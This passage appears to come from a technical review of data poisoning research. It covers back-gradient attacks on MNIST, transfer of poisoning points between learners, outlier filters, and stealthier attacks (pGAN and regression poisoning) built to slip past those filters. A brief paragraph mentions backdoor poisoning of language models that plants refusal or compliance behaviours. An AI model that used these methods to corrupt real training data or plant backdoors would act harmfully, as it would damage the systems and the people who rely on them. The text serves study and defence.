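Suppose a poisoning point looks like an 8 but is labelled 3, and the model gives it the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the table. The values of p_k − y_k, which always add up to zero, are then 0.6 for class 8, −0.7 for class 3 and 0.1 for the remaining class. If the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1, the first term of the formula raises that pixel's weight for class 3 by an extra 0.07η at the next training update, and lowers it by an extra 0.06η for class 8 and 0.01η for the remaining class. The second term covers the indirect effect of the model's predictions changing. Brightening a pixel that is typical of 8s makes the model more confident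 that the image is an 8, which increases the error on the label 3, so the point has a larger effect on the weights of all its bright pixels.

If u_k is the part of the vector u that belongs to class k, the product that the backward pass needs is

M u = Σ_k [(p_k − y_k) u_k + (u_k · x_c) p_k (w_k − w̄)].

On MNIST this takes some thirty thousand multiplications and is exact, so the attacker does not need the approximation with a small number h.

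The formula also shows that the attack makes an image labelled 3 more like an 8 and less like a 3. At the start of the backward pass, u is the gradient of the validation loss. A validation image v contributes (q_k − t_k) v to u_k, where q_k is the model's probability for class k and t_k is 1 for the image's own label and 0 otherwise. The first term of M u therefore adds multiples of the validation images to the poisoning point. Suppose v is a genuine 8 with the same probabilities of 0.6 for class 8, 0.3 for class 3 and 0.1 for the rest. The sum of the products is 0.6 × (−0.4) + (−0.7) × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44. The minus sign in the backward pass turns this into a change of +0.44η v, which brightens the poisoning point wherever the 8 is bright. For a genuine 3 with probabilities of 0.3 for class 8, 0.6 for class 3 and 0.1 for the rest, the change is −0.47η v, which darkens the poisoning point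 wherever the 3 is bright.

In the error-specific attack, the validation 8 is labelled 3 and contributes 0.86η v for the same point, about twice as much. If D'_val contains only 8s, the genuine 3s contribute nothing. These figures cover only the last training step and the first term, but they show how the attacker's choice of labels changes the image.

Adding the same vector to all ten softmax weight vectors changes all ten scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without a weight penalty, the training objective is therefore flat in at least 784 directions, and its Hessian has no inverse. The implicit gradient formula uses that inverse, so it fails as written. The back-gradient is convenient here because its backward pass does not need the inverse.

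### A demonstration with three classes

Before turning to digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the two objectives on an artificial dataset with three classes, drawn as coloured points in a plane. The victim was a multiclass logistic regression classifier, and the attacker added a single poisoning point labelled "blue". The error-generic attack moved this point to raise the validation loss. The error-specific attack moved it to get red points classified as blue while the other points kept their labels.

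Because the problem had only two features, Muñoz-González and colleagues could plot the validation loss for every position of the poisoning point, with arrows for the back-gradients and a line for the path the point took. They also plotted the share of validation points the model misclassified. An attacker cares about this share but cannot follow its gradient, because it stays constant until a point crosses a decision boundary and then jumps. The researchers judged the log-loss a good approximation to it. The evidence is a set of plots from one small problem, with no measure of agreement, but it tests the use of log-loss in place of the error separately from the rest of the attack.

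### The two attacks on MNIST

Both digit attacks targeted multiclass logistic regression, and the attacker had full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated each attack on ten random splits of the data.

| | Error-generic attack | Error-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Any wrong digit | 8s read as 3s |
| Training digits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
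| Validation digits | 1,000 | 4,000, of which only the 8s count |
| Test digits | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Back-gradient steps T | 60 | 60 |
| Starting images | Copies of random training digits | Copies of random 3s and 8s from the training data |
| Labels | Changed at random | 3s labelled 8, and 8s labelled 3 |
| Points added | Up to 60 | Up to 40 |
| Largest poisoning fraction | 5.7% | 3.8% |

The error-generic attack almost doubled the test error. It affected all ten digits to a similar degree, though 5s were easier to poison than the rest. Wongrassamee had run a very similar attack with the same split sizes, and the error rose by about 9 percentage points. If the rise in the 2017 paper was about as large, the clean classifier must have been getting somewhat more than 9% of digits wrong. Wongrassamee's attack also affected 5s more than other digits, and it affected 1s less.

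Muñoz-González and colleagues compared the optimised points with random label flipping. They gave genuine digits from the validation set random wrong labels and added the same number of them to the training data. These did much less harm than the optimised points, but they are a weak baseline. With ten digits there are 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label, so 60 random flips amount to fewer than one per combination, and many of them probably work against each other. A fairer test of the optimisation would be to choose the wrong labels deliberately, for instance by giving each image the wrong label to which the model gives the lowest probability. Wongrassamee chose his starting labels by a similar rule, taking the label with the highest loss, but his comparison of attacks does not include these points without optimisation.

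In a smaller experiment, run to compare with a test on a convolutional network, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked logistic regression on the digits 1, 5 and 6 by adding 10 points to 1,000 training images. Optimised points raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. The optimised images were visibly different from the original digits, so a person looking through the training data might have noticed them.

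### Turning 8s into 3s

The error-specific attack raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50%. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the error on the other digits hardly changed. The paper also plots the test error measured against the attacker's labels, so that curve falls as the attack succeeds.

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared the errors of the clean and poisoned models using confusion matrices, which show how often a model gives each of the ten answers for each true digit. They subtracted the clean model's matrix from the poisoned model's. After the error-specific attack, the main change was that the model read 8s as 3s. For the error-generic attack, Wongrassamee's matrices show fewer correct answers for all ten digits, with no obvious pattern in the extra mistakes.

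He also tried a "targeted" attack, in which he started from images of 3s and labelled them 8. By his description, the main differences from his other attack were the starting images and labels, and he does not mention relabelling the validation set. Adding 60 points raised the overall error by about 3 percentage points, and the errors were more scattered. The model classified various other digits as 8s and 8s as various other digits, and it lost accuracy on 3s, 8s and 5s, in that order. The runs differ in other ways too, but this suggests that steering the errors towards a single wrong answer requires the relabelled validation set, not just a suitable choice of starting points.

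The error-specific attack is larger than the poisoning fraction of 3.8% makes it look. A training set of 1,000 digits contains only about 100 eights, so 40 points aimed at that one digit are a large addition. Some of these points may have worked against the attacker at first, because an image of a 3 labelled 8 teaches the model to read 3s as 8s, the opposite of the goal. This may be why the error on 3s rose slightly. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a comparison with random label flips only for the error-generic attack, so it is unclear how much of the damage in the error-specific attack came from optimising the images and how much from relabelling 3s and 8s.

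### Limits of a small training set

Each split used 10,000 of the 70,000 images in MNIST, with only 1,000 for training. With so few training images, many of the model's 7,840 parameters are poorly determined, and a few bad examples can change them a lot. A model trained on the full 60,000 training images would be better to begin with, and 60 poisoning points would make up only 0.1% of its data.

An attacker could keep the poisoning fraction the same by adding 3,600 points. These experiments don't show whether the error would still double. Crafting the points one at a time with the same settings would take 3,600 times as much computation, because there would be 60 times as many points and each training step would run over 60 times as much data. Wongrassamee stopped at 60 points because he had run out of time and computing power.

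More classes also make it harder to choose the labels. The back-gradient improves an image once the attacker has fixed its label, but it doesn't help decide how many points should carry each label. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) addresses this problem for support vector machines. With k classes, an attack may need k(k − 1) distinct points, which is 90 for ten digits. Two of the paper's attacks would have to search over the proportions of these points, which takes time exponential in k². A third, called min-max, sets the proportions automatically. On ten-class MNIST with 3% poisoned data, it raised the test error to 15.2% or 13.7%, depending on which of two defences the victim used.

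Many later studies avoid the issue by using only two classes. For example, when Costa and colleagues tested their method for logistic regression in 2026, they merged the several types of glass in one dataset into two groups.

### Earlier multiclass attacks

Muñoz-González and colleagues state that they were the first to consider poisoning in multiclass classification and that previous work covered only two-class learners. Wongrassamee makes the same claim for his project. At least three earlier works are relevant to the claim, and the 2017 paper cites none of them.

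Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a procedure that generates harmful training examples for any learning algorithm. It works even when the attacker knows only statistics of the training data, and they tested it on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The examples either make the model more likely to predict a specific class or cause arbitrary errors. This is the distinction between error-specific and error-generic attacks, though the paper does not use those terms. The distinction alone does not make the attack multiclass, because an attacker can also prefer one kind of mistake in a two-class diagnosis, where false alarms differ from missed illnesses.

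In *AUROR*, Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) attacked a system in which 30 users train a shared model. Each user computes gradients on their own 2,000 MNIST digits and sends them to a server with some noise added for privacy. A malicious user fills their whole dataset with copies of their images of one digit, the source, and labels them as another, the target. Shen and colleagues tried this for pairs of digits across all ten classes. When 10% of the users were malicious, the model classified the source digit as the target 65% of the time on average, ranging from 3% for 4s read as 0s to 94% for 0s read as 6s. When 30% were malicious, the average was 96%, and the model's overall accuracy, which was 86% without an attack, fell by 24 percentage points on average.

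They also poisoned a network that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign. When 30% of users were malicious, the network misclassified 79% of bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal signs and 61% of 20 km/h speed-limit signs as 80 km/h ones.

These are error-specific attacks on multiclass problems, and they predate the 2017 paper. The attacker only flips labels and never alters an image. With 10% malicious users, poisoned copies replace 6,000 of the 60,000 training images, while the honest users hold only about 5,400 genuine images of the source digit. The training set therefore contains more mislabeled images of that digit than correctly labeled ones.

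*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, March 2017) describes the attack most similar to the back-gradient attack, tested on all ten classes of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Yang, Wu and colleagues started from a trained network, let it take one training step on a single poisoned image, and measured the loss on a group of normal images. They then changed the poisoned image to increase that loss, which makes the attack error-generic.

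In the notation used so far, Yang and colleagues' poisoning gradient is −η M g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the normal images. This is exactly the back-gradient for T = 1, with the poisoning point as the only training example in the step. They considered M too difficult to compute, so they changed the image's features slightly, one at a time, and repeated the training step for each, 784 times for a digit and 3,072 times for a photograph. With 1,000 normal images in the group, crafting one poisoned image took 346 seconds on MNIST and 3,448 seconds on CIFAR-10. Computing the product M g directly would have given them the whole gradient from two passes of the poisoned image through the network.

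They sped up the attack in a different way, by training a second network to produce the poisoned images. This network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They adjusted it according to how much damage its last image had done. It took about 4 seconds per image on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.82% | 71.20% |
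| After the feature-by-feature attack | 8.84% | 20.51% |
| After the autoencoder attack | 16.59% | 20.74% |

An accuracy of 8.84% on ten digits is no better than guessing. On MNIST, a mislabelled image without any optimisation reduced the accuracy to about 70%, so the optimisation caused most of the drop. But the victim in this experiment is unusually vulnerable. It updates on the poisoned image alone, with no clean data in the same step to counteract it, whereas the victim in the back-gradient attack trains on 1,000 clean digits along with the poisoning points. Yang and colleagues expected regular retraining of a much larger network to weaken their attack.

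The two groups were probably working at the same time, since Wongrassamee's report, dated June 2017, lists an earlier version of the back-gradient paper as submitted to a conference. Later papers do not always separate the two groups' contributions. The survey by Cinà and colleagues groups the two attacks together, while *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) credits the back-gradient paper, without qualification, with extending availability attacks to multiclass problems.

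Shen and colleagues poisoned a multiclass classifier in 2016, so Muñoz-González and colleagues were wrong to claim that they were the first. Nor was theirs the first optimised attack on more than two classes, since Yang and colleagues had already made one. Compared with these works, Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to treat multiclass poisoning as a bilevel problem in which the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together, to give error-generic and error-specific attacks separate objectives within that problem, and to optimise the poisoning points by differentiating through many training steps. They also claim the first attack on a deep network that takes all its layers into account and uses no surrogate learner. This is true only of attacks that follow a whole training run, because Yang and colleagues had already updated every layer of a convolutional network, although for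 just one step.

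## Spam and ransomware detectors, and transfer between learners

Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested the back-gradient attack on two-class problems in security, where the learner had to tell spam from ordinary email or ransomware from harmless programs. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's computer or files until they pay. They attacked three learners on the same data to check whether poisoning points crafted against one learner also damage the others.

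### The data and the learners

Spambase is a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. The experiments used 54 yes-or-no features, each showing whether a particular word occurs in the email.

Sgandurra, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Dynamic Analysis of Ransomware*, built the ransomware dataset by running 582 ransomware samples and 942 harmless programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no harm. They recorded whether each program called particular Windows functions, touched particular files, directories or registry entries, or contained particular strings of text in its code, and kept the features that best separated ransomware from harmless programs. Their logistic regression classifier misclassified 2.4% of programs on average, compared with 5.6% for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines.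 The poisoning experiments used 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs, with 400 features.

The three learners were logistic regression, Adaline and a small neural network. Like logistic regression, Adaline computes a weighted sum of the features, but it fits that sum directly to the label using squared error. The network has one hidden layer of 10 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and squashes it to between −1 and 1, and a softmax layer turns the ten results into two probabilities.

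Each of the ten random splits had 100 training examples and 400 validation examples, which left 4,101 emails or 579 programs for testing. The attacker copied training examples, flipped their labels, and adjusted their features with the back-gradient. The attacker added at most 20 of these points, for a maximum poisoning fraction of 16.7%.

Gradient ascent can move a binary feature to 0.4, but an email either contains a word or doesn't. Muñoz-González and colleagues do not mention rounding the features when they describe the experiment, so some of the poisoning points may not correspond to any email or program that an attacker could produce.

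### Attacks with full knowledge

When the attacker knew everything about the victim, adding about 18 poisoned emails, a poisoning fraction of 15%, raised the error of both linear learners on Spambase to about 30%. The network's error rose to as much as 25%. A filter that let every email through would be wrong 39% of the time, so the poisoned linear filters were not much better than having no filter.

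The results on the ransomware data were similar, except that the network was as vulnerable as the linear learners. Its greater robustness on Spambase was therefore not a general property of neural networks, or at least not of networks this small.

With only 100 clean examples, 18 wrong labels could do a lot of damage even without optimisation. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare these attacks with plain label flipping, so it is unclear how much the back-gradient contributed to the 30%.

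### Using the points against another learner

In the transfer test, the attacker had the victim's training data but did not know its learning algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues used each learner in turn as the surrogate, crafted poisoning points against it, and added those points to the training data of the other two.

Points crafted against Adaline did about as much damage to logistic regression, and vice versa. Both sets of points did less damage to the network, though its error still rose noticeably. Points crafted against the network did much less damage to the two linear learners.

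Muñoz-González and colleagues believed in 2017 that nobody had shown transfer for poisoning attacks before. Zhao and colleagues have a competing claim, since *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021) reports that they showed, also in 2017, that attacks on training labels transfer to a victim whose learning model the attacker does not know. The attacker in Muñoz-González and colleagues' paper optimises the features instead.

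The poisoning points transferred so well between linear learners partly because a point pushes the weights of both learners along the same line. In two-class logistic regression, the point adds a multiple of x_c to the training gradient, as it does for each class in the ten-digit classifier. In Adaline it does the same, and the multiple is w · x_c − y_c. Only the strength of the push differs, so an email that shifts one filter's weights in a harmful direction will probably do the same to the other's.

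In the network, the point adds a different multiple of x_c to the weights of each hidden unit. The multiple depends on the unit's connection to the output and its current value, both of which depend on the random initial weights. An attack on the network can exploit these details, which a linear learner lacks. In the other direction, a network can sometimes bend its decision boundary around a mislabelled point and leave its other predictions almost unchanged, while a linear learner with 54 weights has less room to do this. The 2017 experiments measured only the resulting errors, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

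### Three quantities that affect transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied the question more systematically. Three of them had also worked on the 2017 paper. They started from a simple approximation. Let a be the poisoning gradient for the victim and b the poisoning gradient for the surrogate, both at the same starting point. The attacker can compute only b, and moves the point a small distance ε in that direction. The victim's validation loss then rises by about

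ε (a · b) / ‖b‖ = ε ‖a‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

For example, suppose there are two features, a is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. An attacker who knew a would gain 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With a surrogate gradient b of (4, 3), the gain is 0.48. With b equal to (4, −3), it is zero, because the two gradients are at right angles. The gain doesn't depend on the length of b.

The formula contains two of the three quantities that Demontis and colleagues measured. The length ‖a‖ is the size of the victim's gradient, which shows how sensitive the victim is to poisoning regardless of the surrogate. A stronger weight penalty usually makes it smaller by limiting how far the parameters can move. The cosine is the gradient alignment between the victim and a particular surrogate. The third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, is how much the loss at a given point changes when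 the attacker trains the surrogate on a different sample of similar data. If it changes a lot, the attacker may be optimizing toward a maximum that exists only for their own sample.

The approximation holds only for small changes, but an attack can alter an image heavily. It also covers only the gain from moving the point, not the damage the mislabelled starting point does before the attacker changes any features.

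### Transfer between classifiers of 8s and 9s

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on the MNIST digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images and up to 125 added poisoning points (20% of the total). Their surrogates were linear and nonlinear-kernel support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression, each with a weak and a strong weight penalty. The attacker knew neither the victim's learner nor its training data, and trained the surrogate on other data from the same source.

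They computed the poisoning gradients with the implicit formula instead of the back-gradient. They considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem, so they used networks only as victims. They also used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, only as victims, because forests have no gradient to follow.

The table shows the test error of five of the victims at a poisoning fraction of 20%. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the weight penalty.

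| Points crafted against | Logistic regression, weak | Logistic regression, strong | Kernel machine, weak | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 4% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Logistic regression, weak | 32% | 8% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, strong | 37% | 26% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Kernel machine, weak | 29% | 6% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| The victim itself, with full knowledge | 31% | 28% | 37% | not tested | not tested |

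Not knowing the training data did little to weaken the attack. When the surrogate was the same kind of learner as the victim, with the same penalty, the errors were 32%, 26% and 42%, compared with 31%, 28% and 37% for an attacker with full knowledge.

The weight penalty mattered more. Points crafted against weakly penalised logistic regression raised the error of the strongly penalised version only from 5% to 8%. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate for poisoning is usually one whose penalty is about as strong as the victim's. However, they note that strongly penalised logistic and ridge regression were good surrogates for linear victims in general, as the table shows.

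Some transferred attacks did more damage than the attack with full knowledge, most clearly against the strongly penalised linear support vector machine. Attacking it directly raised its error to 9%, but points crafted against strongly penalised logistic regression raised it to 26%. Gradient ascent stops at a nearby local maximum, and a smoother surrogate can lead it to a higher one. These results show that a gradient attack with full knowledge can fall far short of the worst case, although Muñoz-González and colleagues describe full-knowledge attacks as giving an upper bound on the damage.

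Demontis and colleagues also found that the attack barely changed the starting images when the surrogate was a weakly penalised classifier, and changed them visibly when the penalty was strong. This may be another reason why points crafted against the small network in 2017 did little damage to linear learners. If the attack on a flexible learner barely changes the starting example, the result is little more than an ordinary mislabelled example.

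Gradient alignment only roughly predicts how well an attack will transfer. Across all pairs of surrogate and victim, its correlation with the ratio of transferred to full-knowledge error was 0.31 at a poisoning fraction of 10%, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Variability of the loss mattered less than alignment for poisoning, and attacks built on surrogate support vector machines with more variable losses even transferred better.

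### Are neural networks harder to poison?

On the digits, no surrogate raised any neural network's error above 12%, while the error of several linear victims rose above 30%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that networks have enough capacity to fit the odd-looking poisoning points without changing how they classify other examples.

Their experiment on face photographs makes this less convincing. The task was to recognise one person among six, with 300 training images. At a poisoning fraction of 20%, the error of the two fully connected networks rose from 16–17% to as much as 34%, even though the attacker used simpler surrogates. These networks had as many hidden units as the digit networks and fewer examples to fit, so they should have had even more spare capacity.

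The 2017 ransomware results suggest the same. With 400 features and 100 training examples, even the linear learners had more weights than examples, yet they were about as vulnerable as the network. Spare capacity may help on some data, but neither attackers nor defenders can assume that it will.

### What an attacker can expect without knowing the learner

If the victim uses a linear classifier, an attacker with a linear surrogate can expect to do most of the damage that full knowledge would allow. In the digit experiment, points crafted against strongly penalised logistic regression raised the error of all six linear victims from 4–5% to between 26% and 40%. The same points had almost no effect on the kernel machines, random forests and neural networks. The attacker therefore needs at least a good guess about the type of learner, and cannot tell from the surrogate alone whether the guess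 is right.

The transfer tests on spam and ransomware favored the attacker, who had the same 100 training examples as the victim. The digit results suggest that similar data can be good enough, but such data are easier to find for handwritten digits than for one company's email. In both studies the attacker also knew the features, which for a spam filter means knowing which words it counts.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies transfer between much larger models. It examines backdoor attacks on language models, in which the attacker selects a set of training examples to poison. When the planted behaviour was refusal or compliance, many of the sets selected using only LLaMA-3-8B worked better than random sets on average across nine other models. For a third behaviour, called "command", the results varied more, and the attacker often had to select a new set for each model.

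## Filtering out the poisoning points as outliers

In the attacks described so far, the victim trains on all the data they receive. A victim who checks the data first may easily find the poisoning points, because points built only to do damage often look quite different from genuine ones.

### Why the points drift away from genuine data

The attacker chooses poisoning points to do as much damage as possible. The only constraint is that each feature must stay within its allowed range, so the points can lie far from real emails or digits.

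With a linear classifier, the attacker has a strong reason to place the poisoning point x_c far from the genuine data. The gradient of the point's loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of x_c. For squared error that multiple also grows with x_c, so doubling a large x_c makes the gradient about four times as large.

Paudice and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a standard deviation of about 0.77 in each direction. They added one poisoning point to 50 training points and let it move within a square running from −4 to 4 on each axis. It ended up on the edge of the square, where every position is more than three standard deviations from both centres.

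Pixels can only range from black to white, which limits how far a poisoning digit can move. But the gradient still tends to move it away from the genuine images that share its label, as in the ten-digit attack.

### A filter built from trusted data

Paudice and colleagues turned this weakness into a defence. It needs a batch of data that someone has checked by hand, and it works as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples by label.
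2. Give each trusted example a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label.
3. For each label, set a threshold that a chosen share of the trusted examples, say 99%, stay below.
4. When new data arrive, score every example against the trusted examples that carry its label, and delete it if the score is above the threshold.
5. Train the classifier on what is left.

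With 100 trusted 7s and a share of 95%, for example, the filter deletes any new image labelled 7 that is about as unusual as the five most unusual trusted 7s, or more so. Lowering the share removes more poisoning points but also more genuine examples. The defender does not need to know how many poisoning points there are or which learner will use the data.

The tests used Spambase, with 200 training emails and 200 trusted ones, and the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 800 of each. The victim was a linear classifier fitted with squared error, plus a LASSO penalty for the digits. The attacker added points to the clean data and knew everything except that there was a filter. The filter used the fifth-nearest-neighbour score and a 99% threshold. The table gives the average test error over ten random splits.

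| Poisoning fraction | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 4.8% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 9.1% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| 13.0% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| 16.7% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

With the filter, the error on the spam data was the same at every poisoning fraction, so the filter probably deleted all the poisoning points. On the digits, the filter prevented most of the damage, but the error still nearly doubled. Three of the other four scoring methods did about as well or slightly worse on both datasets. The fourth, which compares how densely packed the data are around each point, gave the best results on spam and the worst on digits, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

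Paudice and colleagues propose checking a small fraction of the data, but in their experiment the trusted set was as large as the training set. A defender with 800 trusted digits could train on those alone and expect an error of about 3.7%, lower than the 7.0% the filter achieved on poisoned data. The filter is worth using only when the new data greatly outnumber the trusted data, and the experiment did not cover that case.

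### Does the result apply to back-gradient points?

Paudice and colleagues filtered out the poisoning points from an attack that used the implicit gradient against two-class linear models. They cite the back-gradient attack but did not test it, and they mention multiclass problems only in a footnote saying that a similar scheme would work. Later papers have overstated this result. For example, the 2019 paper on pGAN, described below, states that a detector of this kind was "proven to be effective" against the 2017 back-gradient attack.

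For linear classifiers, the result probably carries over. The back-gradient is another way of computing the same kind of derivative, and the 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues has the same objective and the same loose limits on feature values. The digits they crafted against logistic regression were visibly altered, which should make them easier to detect.

The poisoning points against a convolutional network, by contrast, looked identical to the original digits but had the wrong label, so a filter would be dealing with ordinary mislabelled images. They also did very little damage. The 2017 paper leaves testing filters to future work.

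### Mislabelled examples are harder to catch

Paudice and colleagues also tested the filter against two label-flipping attacks. One flips the labels of genuine examples picked at random. The other picks the examples whose flipped labels would have the largest error under a classifier trained on clean data. They chose the starting points for the optimised attack the same way.

On Spambase, at a poisoning fraction of 16.7%, the optimised attack caused a higher error than random flips when there was no filter (19.5% against 18.0%). It caused a lower error than random flips (11.6% against 14.9%) when a filter scored each email by its distance to the nearest of 20 sampled trusted emails.

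Emails with flipped labels are hard to filter out because they are still real emails, and with only 54 yes-or-no features, many spam messages resemble some legitimate message. Flipped digits are easier to filter because a 1 doesn't look much like a 7. On the digits, the filter also limited the damage from carefully chosen label flips, but on Spambase it had little effect on them.

Paudice and colleagues compared their filter with a training method designed for data with wrong labels, which corrects the loss using estimates of how often each label is flipped. This method worked on the digits, but on Spambase with random label flips, the classifier did worse with it than with no defence.

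### Building the filter into the attack

An attacker who expects an outlier filter can design the poisoning points to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this against five filters at once. Each filter deletes the 5% of each class that score highest on one measure: distance from the class centre, distance from that centre along the line between the two class centres, distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour, distance from the main directions of variation in the data, or loss under a model trained on all the data.

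The attacker used two tricks to evade outlier filters. The first is to put the poisoning points close together, so that each has near neighbours. This barely weakens the attack, because for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct points (one per class) can have the same effect on the model as any larger set, under mild conditions. The second is to change the projection in the gradient attack, so that each step ends by moving the point to the nearest position that has valid feature values and that the two centre-based filters would accept.

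Even with this projection, the standard gradient attack could not push the error of a spam classifier on the Enron emails above 10%, whichever of the five outlier filters the victim used. By adding points equal to 3% of the clean data, the strongest improved attack raised that error from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7 an improved gradient attack had almost no effect, so the dataset matters a great deal. The loss-based filter also regained much of its effectiveness when the victim used a loss function the attacker did not expect.

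Clustering the poisoning points works against the five filters because they learned what is normal from the poisoned data. It would not help against the filter of Paudice and colleagues, which measures distances only to trusted examples. Keeping the points inside the region that this filter accepts could still work, but the attacker would have to guess where the boundary lies.

### pGAN

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed pGAN, an attack that learns to produce inconspicuous points without an explicit filter. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network turns random numbers into images and a discriminator network learns to tell those images from real ones. As each network improves, the other has to improve too, until the generated images look real.

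pGAN adds the victim's classifier, or a stand-in for it, as a third network. The classifier trains on a mixture of genuine and generated images. For a generated image x with a fixed label, let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is genuine, and let ℓ(x) be the classifier's loss on x. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

α log(1 − D(x)) − (1 − α) ℓ(x).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the discriminator and damage. At α = 1 only the discriminator counts, which gives an ordinary image generator, and at α = 0 only damage counts. With a value in between, the generator produces images near the border between two classes, such as 5s with some features of a 3.

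This formula avoids the bilevel problem, so the attacker never has to differentiate through training and can produce thousands of points with little compute. However, ℓ(x) is the loss on the poisoning points, whereas the back-gradient attack maximises the loss on clean validation data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang point out that a model can fit the clean data well and still have a high loss on a few poisoning points.

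The main tests used the digits 3 and 5, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The attacked model was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 500 images per class after filtering with trusted data as Paudice and colleagues recommend. The poisoning points were labeled 5 or ankle boot and replaced genuine images with the same label.

At α = 0.1, the error on digits rose from 2.5% to more than 12% at a poisoning fraction of 40%. This is a very strong attack, since 80% of the images labelled 5 are then poisoning points. The error on Fashion-MNIST was higher without an attack (4.75%) but rose less. For digits, the filter deleted a smaller share of the poisoning points than of the genuine images whenever α was at least 0.1. The generator avoids rare-looking images, while genuine handwriting includes some very unusual ones.

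The attack also worked with ten classes. To make a classifier misclassify 3s as 5s, the attacker trained pGAN on only those two digits, then used the generated points to poison a ten-class network trained on 10,000 images. At a poisoning fraction of 4%, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. Those 400 poisoning points are a lot compared with the roughly 900 genuine 5s in a training set of that size.

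The researchers compared pGAN with flipping the labels of genuine digits that were already close to the other class, which makes the flips harder to detect. pGAN caused more errors, nearly all of the kind the attack targeted, while label flipping increased errors in both directions. They did not compare pGAN with the back-gradient attack, which they considered too computationally demanding for networks and datasets of this size. In a separate test with a fixed poisoning fraction of 20%, the gap in error between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

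### Stealth as part of the objective

pGAN gave up the bilevel problem to gain stealth. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, kept both. Regression predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. The label is therefore a number too, and the attacker can follow a gradient for it as well as for the features.

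Their attacker maximises

α × (validation loss) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

where α is now the weight on damage, the reverse of its role in pGAN. The risk depends on r, the gap between a poisoning point's label and the prediction of a model trained on clean data, and on σ, the typical size of that gap for genuine data. For a single point it works out as

¼ (r² − σ²)².

The risk is zero for a point exactly σ away from the clean prediction, 2.25σ⁴ at a distance of 2σ, and 16σ⁴ at 3σ. A point on the prediction has a small risk of 0.25σ⁴, which discourages the attacker from choosing harmless points. The paper says the function penalises points near the edges of the band within σ of the prediction, but the formula favours them. Because the two terms can differ greatly in size, the attacker divides each by a reference value. Without this step, the points jumped from extreme outliers to ordinary-looking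 data as α fell.

The attacker computes the gradient by going backwards through training, much as in the 2017 attack. The main change is that the vector d, which collects the poisoning gradient, starts with the derivative of the risk's direct dependence on the poisoning point instead of zero. The backward pass then adds the effect through the model's parameters. The number of steps T was between 30 and 100, and the victim also trained for exactly T steps, which avoids the mismatch that a truncated gradient causes when the victim trains for longer.

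The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on linear regression with four datasets (loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use) and on small neural networks with the first two. Poisoning points replaced up to 45% of the training data. They used three defences at this stage:

- TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the training points with the lowest loss.
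- SEVER deletes points whose gradients stand out from the rest.
- Huber regression limits the influence of points with large errors.

With no defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage. But when stealth had 90% of the weight (α = 0.1), most defences gave the model a higher error than no defence. Even against attacks that ignored stealth, some defences helped only below a poisoning fraction of about 15%. The networks were more vulnerable than linear regression, and the defences protected them less well on the loan data.

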